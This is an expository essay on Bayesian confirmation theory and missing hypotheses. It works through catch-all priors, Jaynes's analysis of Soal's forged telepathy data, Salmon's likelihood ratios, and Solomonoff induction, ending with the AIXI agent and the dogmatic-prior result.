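# Bayesian confirmation theory and the requirement to consider every hypothesis

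## Bayes' rule, confirmation and the ideal reasoner

Bayesian confirmation theory, which philosophers of science and statisticians share, is an account of how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. A Bayesian reasoner starts from a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as evidence arrives. The textbook version assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list. This raises the questions of whether a perfect Bayesian must consider every possible hypothesis, and what follows for people, who cannot.

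Bayesian confirmation theory is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the doctrine of chances appeared in 1763, two years after his death. The theory in its present form was mostly developed in the twentieth century. It holds that belief comes in degrees that obey the laws of probability, and that evidence changes those degrees by a fixed rule.

### Degrees of belief

A probability here is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident a particular person is that a statement is true. In *The Philosophy of Statistics*, the statistician Dennis Lindley (2000) defined the scale by comparison with drawing a ball from an urn. If someone is exactly as unsure about rain tomorrow as about blindly drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 30 of them red, that person's probability of rain is 0.3. Someone with a better forecast may have a different probability, so Lindley refused to speak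 of *the* probability of an event, only of a person's probability given what that person knows.

These numbers combine the way proportions of balls do. If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. The probability that two statements are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. The probability of A given B is written P(A | B) and equals P(A and B) divided by P(B).

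The best-known argument that a person's confidence should obey the rules of probability is about betting. Hanti Lin's *Bayesian Epistemology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives a small example. A woman has confidence 0.75 in some statement and 0.30 in its denial, which add up to more than 1. She will therefore pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the statement is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. The two tickets cost her $105, and she will collect exactly $100 whatever happens. Bayesians call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a person whose degrees of belief follow the probability rules is immune to it. Lindley surveys other arguments for the same rules, based on penalty scores for bad forecasts and on axioms about rational decisions.

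### Conditionalisation and Bayes' theorem

Suppose 1 in 100 people who come to a clinic have a certain disease. A test for it is positive in 90% of those who have the disease and in 5% of those who do not. Before a patient takes the test, there are four possibilities, and the multiplication rule gives each a probability.

| Possibility | Before the test | Strike out what the result rules out | Rescale to add up to 1 |
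|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, positive result | 0.0090 | 0.0090 | 0.154 |
| Disease, negative result | 0.0010 | 0 | 0 |
| No disease, positive result | 0.0495 | 0.0495 | 0.846 |
| No disease, negative result | 0.9405 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.0585 | 1 |

The test comes back positive. Conditionalisation is the rule that the new probability of a statement should be its old probability given the evidence learned. The last two columns apply it in the steps set out in Lin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The reasoner sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then divides the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.0585, so that they add up to 1. Both remaining rows fit the positive result equally well, so the reasoner has no reason to change the ratio between them, which stays at 5.5 to 1 in favour of no disease.

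Bayes' theorem does the same work in one line. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the reasoner takes the evidence into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. For hypotheses H₁, H₂, … Hₙ and evidence E:

P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) ÷ [P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) + P(E | H₂) × P(H₂) + … + P(E | Hₙ) × P(Hₙ)]

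The numerator of Bayes' rule is the likelihood of H₁ times its prior. The denominator is the total probability of the evidence, with one term for every hypothesis. The philosopher James Hawthorne, in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, describes this total as an average of the likelihoods across all the alternatives, weighted by their priors. In the clinic there are only two hypotheses, disease and no disease, so the posterior probability of disease is (0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or 0.009 ÷ 0.0585, about 15.4%. The figure is low because there are so many more healthy patients than sick ones that false positives outnumber true positives.

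"Prior" and "posterior" are relative terms, as Lindley points out, since today's posterior is tomorrow's prior. If the patient takes the test again and tests positive again, the calculation starts from 15.4% and ends at about 77%, assuming the test's errors on the two occasions are independent.

### What it means to confirm

Evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability, that is, when P(H | E) is greater than P(H), and disconfirms it when it lowers that probability. This sense of "confirm" is weaker than the ordinary one, which suggests settling the matter. The first positive test confirms that the patient has the disease, although she probably does not have it, and disconfirms that she is free of it. Vincenzo Crupi's entry on confirmation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised in 2025, also uses a rare disease to distinguish a rise in probability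 from a high probability. Philosophers have often confused the two and have needed reminding of the difference for decades.

The definition can be rearranged into a test that is easier to apply. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H exactly when P(E | H) is greater than P(E), meaning that the evidence is more probable under the hypothesis than it is overall. In the clinic example, these probabilities are 0.90 and 0.0585. Because P(E) is the denominator of Bayes' theorem, even whether evidence confirms a hypothesis at all depends on how probable that evidence is under the alternatives.

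How strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis is more contentious, because there are several ways to measure the rise in probability. These include subtracting the prior from the posterior, dividing the posterior by the prior, and dividing the likelihood of the hypothesis by the likelihood of its denial. For the patient, these measures give 0.144, 15.4 and 18. For someone whose prior probability of disease is 50%, a positive result on the same test raises it to about 95%, and the measures give 0.447, 1.9 and 18. The test therefore confirms disease more strongly for the second patient on the first measure, less strongly on the second, and equally on the third. Crupi's survey records philosophers on several sides of this dispute. For most questions about missing hypotheses, the direction of the change is enough.

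The definition also covers falsification and successful prediction. If a hypothesis logically entails that something will happen and it does not, the likelihood is 0 and so is the posterior. If it does happen, the likelihood is 1 and the posterior is the prior divided by the probability of the evidence, so a successful prediction raises the posterior more when it was surprising. General relativity entails that the Sun's mass bends passing starlight, and Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the bending during the eclipse of 29 May 1919. Someone who gave the theory a prior of 0.1 and the bending a probability of 0.2 should then have raised the theory's probability to 0.5, but only to 0.125 if they had already thought the bending 80% probable.

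### From Carnap to Howson and Urbach

Rudolf Carnap made the largest attempt to build all this into a logic of science, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He wanted probabilities that followed from logic alone, so that the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis would be as impersonal as whether one sentence entails another. Franz Huber works through a simple case in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction*. A language has names for three objects and a word for one property. The property may belong to none, one, two or all three of the objects. Carnap's favoured method gives each of these four cases a probability of 1/4, then splits it equally among the ways the case can come about. Before any observation, the probability that the third object has the property is 1/2. After the first two turn out to have it, the probability is 3/4, so a reasoner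 who uses this method learns from experience. Carnap could count the cases because he had fixed the language beforehand, which determined the complete list of possibilities.

Few philosophers now think that logic alone can single out the right probabilities. The version of confirmation theory that replaced Carnap's keeps his mathematics and his idea that evidence confirms a hypothesis by raising its probability, but it treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach's book, first published in 1989, is one of its standard statements. They allow any prior that obeys the probability rules, and use the theory to describe how evidence should change it. They also helped work out how the Bayesian approach handles the auxiliary assumptions, such as those about instruments, that scientists need to derive predictions from a theory. These assumptions have probabilities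 too, so a failed prediction can lower the probability of a shaky assumption a lot and that of a well-supported theory only slightly. Lindley answered the worry that this makes science a matter of opinion by arguing that scientists who start with very different beliefs typically converge as data accumulate.

### The textbook reasoner

The clinic example was straightforward because the doctor had several advantages that people seldom have together. These are easiest to see by looking at the hypothesis space, the set of hypotheses to which a reasoner assigns probabilities.

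The hypotheses in Bayes' theorem must be mutually exclusive. A patient can have influenza and strep throat at once, so if "influenza" and "strep throat" were separate hypotheses, the sum in the theorem would count patients with both twice. The list should instead be influenza only, strep only, both, and neither. The hypotheses must also cover every possibility. Exactly one of them is then true, so their priors add up to 1.

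Conditionalisation rules out some possibilities and rescales the probabilities of the rest, but it cannot add new ones. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Lindley (1980) described the limiting case of a scientist whose world includes everything, known and unknown. Such a scientist "would never need to rethink his understanding of the world", since he could handle each discovery with Bayes' rule. Lindley thought this was rarely practicable, the main exception being a sample from a finite population, where the list of unknown quantities is complete from the start. He gave the example of a man who works out what he would believe if it rained tomorrow. When it does rain, the man believes something else because his clothes have also got wet, which he had not considered.

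Another requirement is that everything possible has a prior above zero. Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland in 1650. *Cromwell's Law*, on the Cambridge website Understanding Uncertainty, states the rule as giving a probability of 1 only to what logic can show to be true, and 0 only to what logic can show to be false. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior, so a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. A doctor who starts with a probability of exactly 0 for malaria will still have 0 after seeing the parasite under the microscope. Carnap's own systems broke this rule. They gave universal laws such as "all ravens are black" a probability of zero when there were infinitely many objects to cover, so no number of black ravens could raise it. The rule needs some care when the hypotheses form a continuum. Someone who spreads belief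 evenly over every possible bias of a coin gives zero probability to each exact value, including perfect fairness, and a positive probability only to ranges of values.

Finally, the textbook reasoner knows every logical consequence of every hypothesis and never miscalculates a likelihood. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience. Most real people, by contrast, would give a probability of 0.1 to the millionth digit of π being a 7, an example from Lindley's 1980 paper, although calculation would settle the question. Logical omniscience would remain a difficulty even if the list of hypotheses were complete.

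Unconsidered hypotheses bear on the other demands: that the hypothesis space be exhaustive, that it never change, and that everything possible start above zero. These demands are closely related. Suppose a doctor assigns three diseases priors that add up to 1. Anything else the patient might have then has a probability of zero, whether or not the doctor thought of it. She has broken Cromwell's rule by omission, and further tests will not correct the mistake as long as she keeps conditionalising over the same three diseases.

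Bayesians can make any list of hypotheses logically exhaustive by adding a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the explicit hypotheses is true. An explicit hypothesis is one that somebody has formulated and that fixes how probable each observation would be. Hawthorne's example of a catch-all is "the patient has an unrecognized disease", and "neither" played the same part in the list of throat infections. The catch-all adds one term to the denominator of Bayes' theorem, its prior times its likelihood. Its prior is whatever probability the explicit hypotheses leave over: if their priors add up to 0.95, the catch-all gets 0.05. Its likelihood is harder to determine. The likelihood of "no disease" was known in the clinic because people without the disease had taken the test, and 5% of them had tested positive. Nobody has a comparable record for patients with unrecognized diseases. Hawthorne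 holds that scientists can usually agree on the likelihoods of explicit hypotheses, but makes an exception for the catch-all.

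## What a missing hypothesis does to the calculation

Suppose a doctor has narrowed a patient's illness down to two known diseases, A and B, and gives each a prior of 0.45. She gives the remaining 0.1 to a catch-all hypothesis, that the patient has some unrecognised disease. The patient then develops an odd rash. In medical records, 2% of people with disease A get such a rash, and 0.1% of people with disease B do. Nobody knows how common it is among people with unrecognised diseases, so call that likelihood x.

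The terms in the denominator of Bayes' theorem are 0.009 for A, 0.00045 for B and 0.1x for the catch-all. The posterior of A is therefore 0.009 ÷ (0.00945 + 0.1x), and x could be anything from 0 to 1.

| x | Posterior of A | Posterior of B | Posterior of the catch-all | A's posterior ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.861 | 0.043 | 0.096 | 20 |
| 0.106 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 20 |
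| 0.5 | 0.151 | 0.008 | 0.841 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.004 | 0.914 | 20 |

The last column never changes. The posteriors of A and B have the same denominator, so it cancels when the doctor divides one by the other:

P(A | E) ÷ P(B | E) = [P(A) ÷ P(B)] × [P(E | A) ÷ P(E | B)]

The priors are equal and the likelihoods for A and B are 0.02 and 0.001 respectively, so A is now 20 times as probable as B. The doctor can calculate this ratio without knowing anything about unrecognised diseases.

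She cannot be sure how probable A is, because its posterior ranges from 0.95 if x is 0 to 0.08 if x is 1. She does not even know whether the rash counts in favour of A. The rash confirms A only if the overall probability of the rash, 0.00945 + 0.1x, is below 0.02, its probability given A. This requires x to be below about 0.106. If x is higher, the rash makes A less probable, even though the rash is 20 times as probable given A as given B.

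Two absolute conclusions hold whatever x is. The rash disconfirms B, because A and B together make the overall probability of the rash at least 0.00945, well above the 0.001 that B gives it. And A's posterior cannot exceed 0.952, since another term in the denominator can only lower it. A doctor who had never thought of a catch-all and gave A and B a prior of 0.5 each would also get 0.952. A posterior calculated from an incomplete list is thus an upper limit on the posterior from a fuller list, if the relative priors and the likelihoods stay the same.

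An x of 1 is extreme, because it would mean that every unrecognised disease always causes the rash. The catch-all's likelihood is the average of the likelihoods of the hypotheses it contains, weighted by their priors. But a much smaller x can still change the result substantially. If one undiscovered disease, with a prior of 0.01, always causes the rash and the others in the catch-all never do, then x is 0.1. A's posterior is then 0.46, close to its prior, and the undiscovered disease's posterior is 0.51.

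### When the unknown term is small enough to ignore

Now suppose that the patient has a fever instead of the rash, and that 90% of people with disease A and 4.5% of people with disease B get the fever. The ratio of the likelihoods is again 20, but A's posterior now lies between 0.77 and 0.95, so the fever confirms A whatever x is. The range is narrower because the terms for A and B in the denominator add up to 0.425, and the catch-all can add at most its prior, 0.1. For the rash, the terms for A and B added up to less than 0.01, so the catch-all could add more than ten times their sum.

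A reasoner can therefore ignore the catch-all hypothesis only when its prior times its likelihood is small compared with the same products for the explicit hypotheses. A small prior for the catch-all does not guarantee this, because if the evidence is improbable on every explicit hypothesis, their products may be even smaller.

Philosophers who apply Bayes' theorem to the history of science have sometimes assumed that if the priors of the known theories add up to nearly 1, they can leave out the rest. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, refute this assumption with an example about an urn. Someone fills the urn with 10¹⁵ balls, tossing a fair coin to choose one of 26 recipes, A to Z. Heads on the first toss means recipe A, a first heads on the second toss means B, and so on, which gives A a probability of about a half, B about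 a quarter and Z about 15 in a billion. Under recipes A to Y, every ball is marked with the recipe's own letter except one, which is marked Z. Under recipe Z, every ball is marked Z.

A person draws one ball, and it is a Z. The chance of drawing a Z was one in 10¹⁵ under each of the first 25 recipes. The draw therefore makes recipe Z almost certain and cuts the probability of A from 0.5 to about 3 in 100 million. But if the person leaves out the three recipes with the lowest priors, X, Y and Z, whose priors add up to about one in ten million, the calculated probability of A stays at 0.5.

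Fitelson and Thomason also prove that leaving out theories with a tiny total prior can produce only a tiny absolute error in the probability of the evidence given that A is false, which shows why the shortcut is tempting. But the posterior depends on the relative error, which can still be large. In the urn example, the absolute error is about 3 in 100 million, but the estimate is about one in 10¹⁵, so it is too low by a factor of 30 million.

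The next example is closer to science. Someone is 99.9999% sure that the Earth is roughly a sphere, but every photograph ever taken from space turns out to show a tetrahedron, a shape so implausible that nobody had bothered to reject it. If the tetrahedron had a prior of one in ten million, the sphere's probability should fall to about one in a thousand. If the tetrahedron is left out of the calculation, the sphere's probability is still 0.99999. The first result implies that the photographs have a likelihood of around one in ten billion if the Earth is a sphere, which is why a prior of one in ten million was enough for the tetrahedron to overtake the sphere.

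Fitelson and Thomason draw two conditions from these cases and hold that a reasoner may ignore unknown theories only if at least one is met. Either the evidence is reasonably probable on some known theory, or it is certain that no unknown theory makes the evidence very probable. These are good rules of thumb, but they cover only likelihoods, and the size of a term also depends on the prior. Suppose the only known theory that predicts the evidence has a likelihood of 0.9 and a prior of one in a million, while the catch-all has a prior of one in a thousand. The first condition holds, but the catch-all's term could still be much larger than all the others.

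The conditions can also fail when there is nothing to worry about. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in 10³⁰, and somebody could always propose that a trickster had fixed exactly that sequence in advance. But there are as many such proposals as there are sequences, and they have to share whatever prior the reasoner gives to trickery. The one that fits gets a minute share, so the fair coin remains more probable. A low likelihood is a warning sign only when some alternative that is not absurdly specific would have made the evidence much more probable.

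Fitelson and Thomason suspect that neither condition often holds in the history of science, though both their worked cases are invented. The philosopher Wesley Salmon describes a real case from nineteenth-century optics in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990). The Scottish physicist David Brewster discovered that sunlight passed through certain gases loses very precise colours, leaving dark lines in its spectrum. A gas would block one wavelength but let through those just above and below it. Physicists then had two serious theories of light, as waves and as particles, and neither could explain why a gas would do this. The explanation came only with the atomic physics of the twentieth century, so in the 1830s it was part of the catch-all and no one could have stated it.

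### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

Sometimes the missing hypothesis is one that anybody could have written down. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gives the standard example in chapter 5 of *Probability Theory*, under the heading *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*. In the 1940s Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, ran long card-guessing experiments with a woman named Gloria Stewart. Chance alone should have made one guess in five correct, or about 7,420 in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal reported 9,410 correct guesses, which is 25.8 standard deviations higher.

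Jaynes first compares the hypothesis that Mrs Stewart was guessing by luck with the hypothesis that she had a telepathic ability that made her right 25.36% of the time, the rate Soal reported. The probability of exactly 9,410 hits is roughly 10⁻¹³⁹ under luck. Under telepathy it is about 0.005, which is still small because many neighbouring totals are nearly as probable. The data therefore favour telepathy by a factor of around 10¹³⁶. Jaynes put his prior for telepathy at about 10⁻¹⁰, so on these figures he should have ended up practically certain of it.

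Jaynes remained unconvinced and thought he was reasoning correctly. The comparison had left out every other way such a report could arise: mistakes in the records, a hidden mirror, a choice to publish only the good days, forgery. Jaynes groups these together as "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A forger can produce 9,410 hits at least as easily as a telepath can, so the two hypotheses have similar likelihoods, and Jaynes thought every form of deception had a higher prior probability than telepathy.

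He gives no figure for deception, but one in a million will serve as an illustration.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior, deception left out | Posterior, deception included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | almost 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Telepathy | 10⁻¹⁰ | practically 1 | 0.0001 |
| Deception | 10⁻⁶ | not considered | 0.9999 |

The report still confirms telepathy in the technical sense, since it raises the probability a millionfold. But it raises the probability of deception by the same factor, and deception started out 10,000 times more probable. A higher score would not help, because once luck is a negligible explanation, the posterior of telepathy depends only on the ratio of its prior to that of deception, and further hits that both explain equally well do not change that ratio. Jaynes concludes that researchers who want people to believe in telepathy have to make deception seem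 less probable than telepathy to their readers.

He had once been in the researchers' position. He and G. L. Bretthorst had developed a Bayesian method for analysing signals that improved the resolution by orders of magnitude, and colleagues at first did not believe them. The two men gave away their programs so that anyone could try the method on data they chose. Doubters were convinced after that, since the trials would have failed if the claims had been deceptive.

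The evidence that could distinguish deception from telepathy emerged slowly in Soal's case, and it pointed to deception. Soal had reported similar scores for another guesser, Basil Shackleton, in experiments that philosophers and parapsychologists admired for their precautions. As the statistician Chris Scott (1988) recounts in *S.G. Soal*, a participant in those experiments had seen Soal changing figures on the score sheets, and in 1973 Scott and a colleague found statistical traces of such changes in three of the 40 sittings. In 1978 Betty Markwick showed that Soal's supposedly random targets repeated earlier runs of digits, with extra digits inserted that were nearly always hits. This pattern would be expected from forgery but not from telepathy. Markwick and Donald West later examined the Stewart records. According to *Samuel George Soal*, in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia,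 most of the surviving score sheets and nearly all the guess sheets were altered copies, some with forged signatures.

Jaynes's reasoning would have been sound even if Mrs Stewart had been telepathic, and he points out that people can reasonably disbelieve someone who is telling the truth. Educated people in the eighteenth century dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky, until a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could examine.

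Jaynes could easily add deception as a hypothesis because he knew what it was. He could judge that its likelihood was about as high as telepathy's and its prior higher. Brewster's contemporaries could not have made either judgement about atomic physics.

### Settling for comparisons

Salmon calls the likelihood of a catch-all hypothesis intractable. The catch-all covers every theory that scientists have not yet thought of, including future great discoveries, so estimating how probable it makes some piece of evidence means guessing the future history of science. He also thinks it is illegitimate to leave the catch-all out, as nineteenth-century physicists did when they asked only how well the wave and particle theories explained each phenomenon.

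Salmon avoids this problem by using only the ratio of two theories' probabilities, which doesn't depend on the catch-all, instead of calculating the probability of either one. On this approach, a scientist should switch from one theory to another when the evidence favours the second by more than the priors favoured the first. Salmon takes the idea that science works this way from the historian Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists abandon a theory only when they have a rival to replace it.

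The proposal keeps much of what makes Bayesian reasoning attractive. Suppose a scientist thinks a coin is ten times as likely to be fair as to be biased 63% towards heads, and 500 tosses give 315 heads. The likelihoods favour the bias by about 27 million to one, so scientists whose priors differed by a factor of a thousand would still agree on which hypothesis was more probable. Salmon's ratio can also handle assumptions added to a theory to account for an observation it seemed unable to explain, as when wave theorists filled space with an invisible ether to carry the waves. The enlarged theory gets a higher likelihood, but a lower prior if the added assumption is far-fetched.

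Salmon acknowledges that his formulas rank existing theories but do not estimate the chance that any of them is true. A ranking may be enough for a physicist who has to choose which of two theories to work with.

Salmon's ratio is less help with Brewster's dark lines. Brewster told the British Association in 1831 that the wave theory was "still burthened with difficulties", though he admitted that no theory had ever explained or predicted so much. He thought the theory was successful but false, and someone who has only the ratio between waves and particles can't express that opinion. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong by then, but his ratio leaves the catch-all out.

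Jaynes's example shows the same limitation with larger numbers. Telepathy beats luck by a factor of 10¹³⁶, and that comparison is correct, but both hypotheses were almost certainly false.

The difficulty is most serious for people who have to act. Suppose a drug for disease A harms anyone without A half as much as it helps someone with A. The doctor should then prescribe it only if the probability of A is above one third. After the rash, A is 20 times as probable as B, but she cannot tell from that ratio whether the probability of A is above one third. She should prescribe the drug only if x is below about 0.18.

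She also has to decide whether to look further. If x is near 0, consulting specialists in rare diseases would waste time. If x is near 1, there is a 91% chance that the patient has something outside her two hypotheses, and she should consult them at once. The ratio is 20 to 1 in both cases, so it can't help her decide. She also can't tell the patient how likely the drug is to work, because that probability is an average over everything the patient might have.

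Comparing A and B would be enough if the doctor had to give one of two drugs, one for A and one for B, and each did the same good to patients with its own disease and the same harm to everybody else. The drug for A would then be the better choice whatever x was. In practice, doctors can usually also wait or order more tests, and the value of those options depends on how probable it is that neither hypothesis is right.

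A middle course between Salmon's ratio and a single posterior is to calculate the posterior for the lowest and highest possible x. If the patient has the fever, the probability of A lies between 0.77 and 0.95. The whole range is above one third, so the doctor can prescribe the drug without estimating x. With the rash, the range runs from 0.08 to 0.95 and includes one third, so her decision depends on x, which she has not estimated. Both ranges assume that 0.1 is a fair prior for an unrecognised disease, and whether it is fair is a difficult question of its own.

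This method becomes less useful as evidence accumulates. Suppose the patient shows ten independent signs, each found in 90% of people with disease A and 4.5% of people with disease B. The chance that someone with A would show all ten is about 0.35, but an unrecognised disease might produce them every time, so A's lowest possible posterior falls from 0.77 to 0.61. After 50 such signs, the lowest is 0.02 and the highest is almost 1, which is too wide a range to be useful even though every sign fitted disease A well. To narrow it, the doctor must either find a complete list of hypotheses or judge how well the ones she has never thought of would have predicted what she saw.

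## Attempts to include every hypothesis

Every computer program can be listed, because a program is a finite string of 0s and 1s. A list that goes through the strings in order of length eventually reaches every program. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, used this fact to describe a reasoner with a complete hypothesis space. Each program that makes predictions is a hypothesis, and the reasoner averages the predictions of all of them. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has developed the idea since 2000, and Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that it solves the problem of how to learn from experience.

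### Averaging over every program

Solomonoff treated all learning as predicting the next item in a sequence, such as tomorrow's weather given a record of past weather, with the items coded as bits. A hypothesis is a program that takes the bits so far and calculates the probability that the next one will be 1. The hypothesis that the bits come from a fair coin always gives 1/2, and the hypothesis that every bit is 0 always gives 0.

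If the shortest program that computes a hypothesis is K bits long, the hypothesis gets a prior of 2⁻ᴷ. This length is called its Kolmogorov complexity. A 10-bit hypothesis gets a prior of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit hypothesis about one in a million. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as reconciling Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, with William of Ockham, who preferred the simplest. Every hypothesis has a prior above zero, as Cromwell's rule requires. The priors add up to no more than 1, as long as no program is the beginning of a longer one.

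The probability of a sequence x is then

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

where each w is the prior of a hypothesis and each ν(x) is its likelihood. This is the denominator of Bayes' theorem, with one term for every program and no catch-all. To predict the next bit, the reasoner divides the probability of x followed by a 1 by the probability of x.

None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. If μ is the true hypothesis and w is its prior, then

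ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x)

for every sequence x. This is the dominance inequality, and it leads to a remarkable guarantee. Take the difference between the mixture's probability for each bit and the true probability, square it, and add up the expected squares over the whole infinite sequence. The total is at most ln(1/w), where ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof is short when the true hypothesis determines every bit in advance. It then gives the observed sequence a probability of 1, so by dominance the mixture gives the first n bits a probability of at least w, however large n is. That probability is also the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the mixture's probability for the bit that actually came next. Taking logarithms shows that the sum of ln(1/p) over all the bits is at most ln(1/w). Since 1 − p is never more than ln(1/p), the probabilities that the mixture gave to the wrong bits also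 add up to at most ln(1/w), and so do their squares. In 1978 Solomonoff proved the version for true hypotheses that involve chance by applying the same argument to the ratio between the true probability of each bit and the mixture's probability.

If the true hypothesis has a prior of 2⁻²⁰, the limit is 20 × 0.693, or about 13.9. Suppose the truth is "every bit is 0" and the rest of the prior is on a fair coin. The mixture gives another zero a probability of 0.5005 after 10 zeros, 0.75 after 20, when the two hypotheses are equally probable, and 0.9995 after 30. The probabilities it gives to a 1 add up to about 10.3 over the infinite sequence, which is within the limit. Whatever the other hypotheses are, the mixture can give the wrong bit a higher probability than the right one at most 20 times. Each such mistake at least halves the product of the probabilities it gave to the actual bits, and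 that product can't fall below 2⁻²⁰.

The limit is less impressive for a complicated truth. If the sequence repeats one picture that takes a million bits to describe, the limit is about 693,000. But nearly all the errors come the first time the picture appears, and after that the reasoner only has to learn that it repeats.

All this assumes that the truth is a computable hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a weak assumption because every known physical system seems to follow rules that a computer could calculate. They also report that even if no program computes the truth, the mixture will predict nearly as well in the long run as any computable method of prediction.

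### New hypotheses under a universal prior

Rathmanner and Hutter claim that this hypothesis space formally solves the problem of new hypotheses, because it already contains every reasonable one. On their account, the atomic explanation of Brewster's dark lines had a prior in 1831, although nobody could have stated the explanation then. A scientist who thinks of a new hypothesis should give it the prior it always had, 2⁻ᴷ, and then update on all the old evidence.

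A prior that halves with each extra bit of program length works well against hypotheses rigged to fit the data. Copying 100 bits of data into a program makes it about 100 bits longer, so its prior falls by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰. This cancels the factor of 2¹⁰⁰ that the program gains over a fair coin by predicting those bits perfectly.

The claim is much weaker when nobody has written down the right hypothesis. Suppose the best program a scientist has found treats her 100 bits of data as tosses of a fair coin, and so gives them a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Suppose also that another program, 60 bits longer, prints exactly those 100 bits. Its prior is 2⁶⁰ times lower and its likelihood 2¹⁰⁰ times higher, so it is 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as probable as the coin hypothesis. The scientist should think the coin hypothesis almost certainly false, but if she calculates with only the programs she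 knows, she may be almost sure that it is true.

Rathmanner and Hutter concede that a practical reasoner will consider only some of the programs, but say that this does no harm because the universal prior of each hypothesis stays the same. They are right about the priors, so the scientist will know what prior to give a missing program once somebody writes it. Until then, her posteriors are wrong, because the posterior of any hypothesis depends on the sum over all of them. She also loses the guarantee, because the bound ln(1/w) depends on the prior w that her own calculation gives to the truth. If she has left the truth out, w is 0 and the bound is infinite. Philosophers have shown that under some conditions a reasoner who adds the truth later can still converge on it.

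### Why no computer can calculate the average

The scientist cannot avoid the problem by using the full average, because no computer can calculate it. To find the probability of x, she would have to know which programs print a sequence that begins with x. She can run a program and wait, but if it has printed nothing after a year, it may be about to print or may run forever without printing. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no general method can tell which. For the same reason, no general method can find the length of the shortest program for a given sequence, or confirm that no short program exists.

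She can, however, approximate the answer from below. She runs more and more programs for longer and longer, adding a program's weight to a running total whenever it prints x. The total never falls and eventually gets as close to the true value as she likes, but she never knows how much is still missing. The missing weight belongs to programs that she has not reached or that have not finished, so it plays the same role as the doctor's catch-all.

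Predictions are harder still, because each is a ratio of two such totals. Both totals keep rising, so the ratio can move in either direction and does not give her even a lower limit. The probabilities themselves also have a flaw, which Neth (2022) discusses in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. Some programs print a few bits and then stop, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 and that it is 1 can add up to less than 1. A reasoner who bet on them would be open to a Dutch book unless she rescaled them.

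Rathmanner and Hutter reply that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. They compare it to perfect chess, which would require searching more games than there are atoms in the universe, although programs that search a small part of those games can beat world champions. Perfect chess is a finite calculation, but they see little practical difference between a calculation that would take too long and one that would never end. Solomonoff's average also has computable substitutes. One, due to the mathematician Leonid Levin, penalizes each program for its running time as well as its length, so that a search can eventually abandon programs that run on without result.

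### The choice of programming language

A hypothesis that takes 20 bits in one programming language may take 200 in another, so its prior depends on the language. Neth illustrates this with a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. But someone could design a language in which "ten zeros, then ones" is a single basic instruction and "zeros forever" takes many steps. A reasoner using that language would expect a 1 next.

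The choice of language has a limited effect on prediction. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another by using a translator, a fixed piece of code placed in front of the program. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) gives the resulting bound: if the translator is 100 bits long, changing the language lowers no hypothesis's prior probability by more than a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. The limit on total prediction error therefore rises by at most 100 × 0.693, or about 69. That is small over millions of predicted bits, but it could allow for error in every prediction a doctor makes about one patient. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest reducing the problem by treating all existing scientific knowledge as the start of the sequence, so that prediction begins with a lot of data.

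The choice of language matters far more to a reasoner who acts. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses Solomonoff's average to predict the results of its actions, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter 2015) proves that no similar limit protects this agent from a bad choice of language. The clearest example is what Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior. Suppose a hypothesis says that the world is just as the usual average predicts while the agent behaves in a certain computable way, but that the first departure brings zero reward forever. For any such way of behaving, however bad, some language gives this hypothesis 100 times the weight of the usual average.

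As long as the agent conforms, both make the same predictions, so the evidence never changes their relative weights. The threat keeps a posterior of about 99%. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent expects at most 0.0099 from doing anything else, so it conforms as long as it expects more than 0.01 from conforming. Every computable hypothesis, including the true one, still has a prior above zero. The agent goes wrong because it will never make the only observation that would expose the false hypothesis. Leike and Hutter note that forcing the agent to explore can reduce the problem.

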